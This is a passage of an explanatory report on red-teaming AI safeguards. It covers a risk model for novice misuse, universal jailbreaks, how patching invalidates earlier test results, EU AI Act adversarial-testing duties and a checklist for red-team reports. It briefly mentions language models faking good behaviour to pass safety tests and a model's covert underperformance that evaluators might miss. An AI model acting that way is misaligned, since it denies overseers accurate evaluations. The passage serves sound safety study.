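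A second model turns this curve into an estimate of risk. Let p(t) be the probability that a novice who spends time t succeeds in causing the harm. If a novice makes Q requests a week with the unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q weeks. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The expected damage per year is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from each success, times the average of p(t) over the amounts of time that novices are willing to spend. The added risk is this figure with the protected assistant minus the same figure with no assistant.

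Suppose every novice gives up after 20 weeks, and each week of useful help from the assistant adds half a percentage point to the chance of success. Without safeguards, they have a 10% chance of success. If the red team needs four weeks to evade the safeguards for every week of help, novices get only four weeks of help in 20, and their chance falls to 2%. If novices without any assistant succeed 1% of the time, the safeguards have reduced the added risk from nine percentage points to one.

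If real attackers needed only two weeks of evasion for each week of help, twenty weeks would contain about 6.7 weeks of help, the chance of success would be 3.3%, and the added risk would be 2.3 percentage points. A twofold error in the red team's estimate would therefore more than double the added risk. These numbers are invented, but Clymer and colleagues' method works the same way.

The complete argument has three main claims. First, helping novices along this path is the only way the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold T. Second, the risk along this path stays below T while the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures. Third, the safeguards will stay in place. The second claim depends on the red team and on a promise to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards for any request. In a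 simulation with example figures, risk passed T three months after one appeared. A month would be too slow to prevent a harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make in such cases.

The weakest premises are probably those the red team cannot test. It measures only E(r), while experts must estimate the number of attempts, novices' patience, the damage and the chance of success. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Only expert judgement supports the premise that the requests represent what real misusers would ask for.

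The premise about the opponent is easier to support, but it compares only individuals. Clymer and colleagues require each red-teamer to be more competent, on average, than an individual novice, and propose hiring skilled people and paying them well for successes. The red team may still be weaker than everyone outside the company put together, and one outsider can publish a method that every novice then uses. The developer in the example therefore keeps testing after release and has the red team look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets.

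The argument also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. One reason Clymer and colleagues give is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason is much weaker in 2026, because OpenAI has admitted that it would probably miss covert underperformance by GPT-6 Astra. Their other reason, that a model with bad goals is unlikely to want to help novices cause this kind of harm, does not depend on what models can hide.

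### What a repair does

When a red team finds a failure, the developer usually fixes it and reports the fix. The failure still refutes the claim about the old version, and the fix creates a new version on which nobody has yet tested the claim.

Suppose a random sample of 1,000 inputs produces five failures. The developer changes the model, runs the same 1,000 inputs again and gets none. The rule of three, which would put the failure rate below about 0.3%, does not apply because the developer used those inputs to make the repair. If the model has only learned to handle those five inputs, its true failure rate is still about 0.5%, and a fresh sample of 1,000 would produce no failures less than 1% of the time. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by not training on the red team's attacks, except through the same patching process used after release. KataGo's developers trained it against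 a known attack, and new versions of the attack still beat it.

The kind of repair determines how much of the earlier testing still applies. A filter that only replaces some replies with a fixed refusal cannot make any single reply more harmful, so if one-reply tests found no harmful replies before the repair, that result still applies. Earlier results no longer support the claim that the assistant answers legitimate questions, because the filter can easily refuse some of them. Long conversations need some new tests even for harmful replies, because a refusal changes what the model reads next. Retraining can change the model's reply to any input, so none of the old results carry over without further argument.

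Majumdar and colleagues ask developers to check that fixes do not introduce new problems. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents working under shared rules, calls for a new certification after any change to the model, its instructions, its resources or the rules. It argues that developers can reuse the testing procedure in a new deployment, but not the numbers from the old one.

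A system can also become less safe without changing, because attackers learn. A claim based on a red-team evaluation should therefore include the date of the test.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the largest general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The text published by the Council of the EU sets stricter rules for models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

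*Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. An explanatory paragraph of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that providers should do this in particular before first putting a model on the market, using internal or independent external testers as appropriate.

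According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can also demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections. Amendments to the Act have postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

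The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

The wording of the duty fits the view of red teaming as discovery. It requires providers to test, record the tests and act on what they find, but it does not specify how strong the opponent must be or what a clean result would show. It also refers to the model, while the public uses products built on that model. Compliance is therefore not evidence that a particular product is safe.

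### What a report has to state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers. Only one result included exact counts of failures and trials for a yes-or-no rate of harm, and none reported how closely the trials were related. Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each type of harm, and argues that most need no new measurement. A developer whose prompts drew no harmful replies would report the upper bound on the failure rate instead of "no harmful outputs". If the harm is too rare for any practical test to rule out, the developer would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

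Combined with the needs of adaptive testing and repair, Kaur's form suggests that a report should state:

- the claim, the type of harm and the attacker it has in mind
- the exact version tested, with its instructions, tools and filters, and how it differs from the product
- where the inputs came from, and how they compare with ordinary use and with real attacks
- who or what the opponent was, with its instructions, access, time and budget
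- what counted as one trial, how many independent trials there were and how many failed
- the judge, its error rates, and who checked its verdicts
- how often the same procedure finds failures in systems known to be bad, and in acceptable ones
- the resulting bound or change in the odds, and the threshold that the developer chose beforehand
- the date of the test, what has changed since, and which tests the developer repeated on fresh inputs
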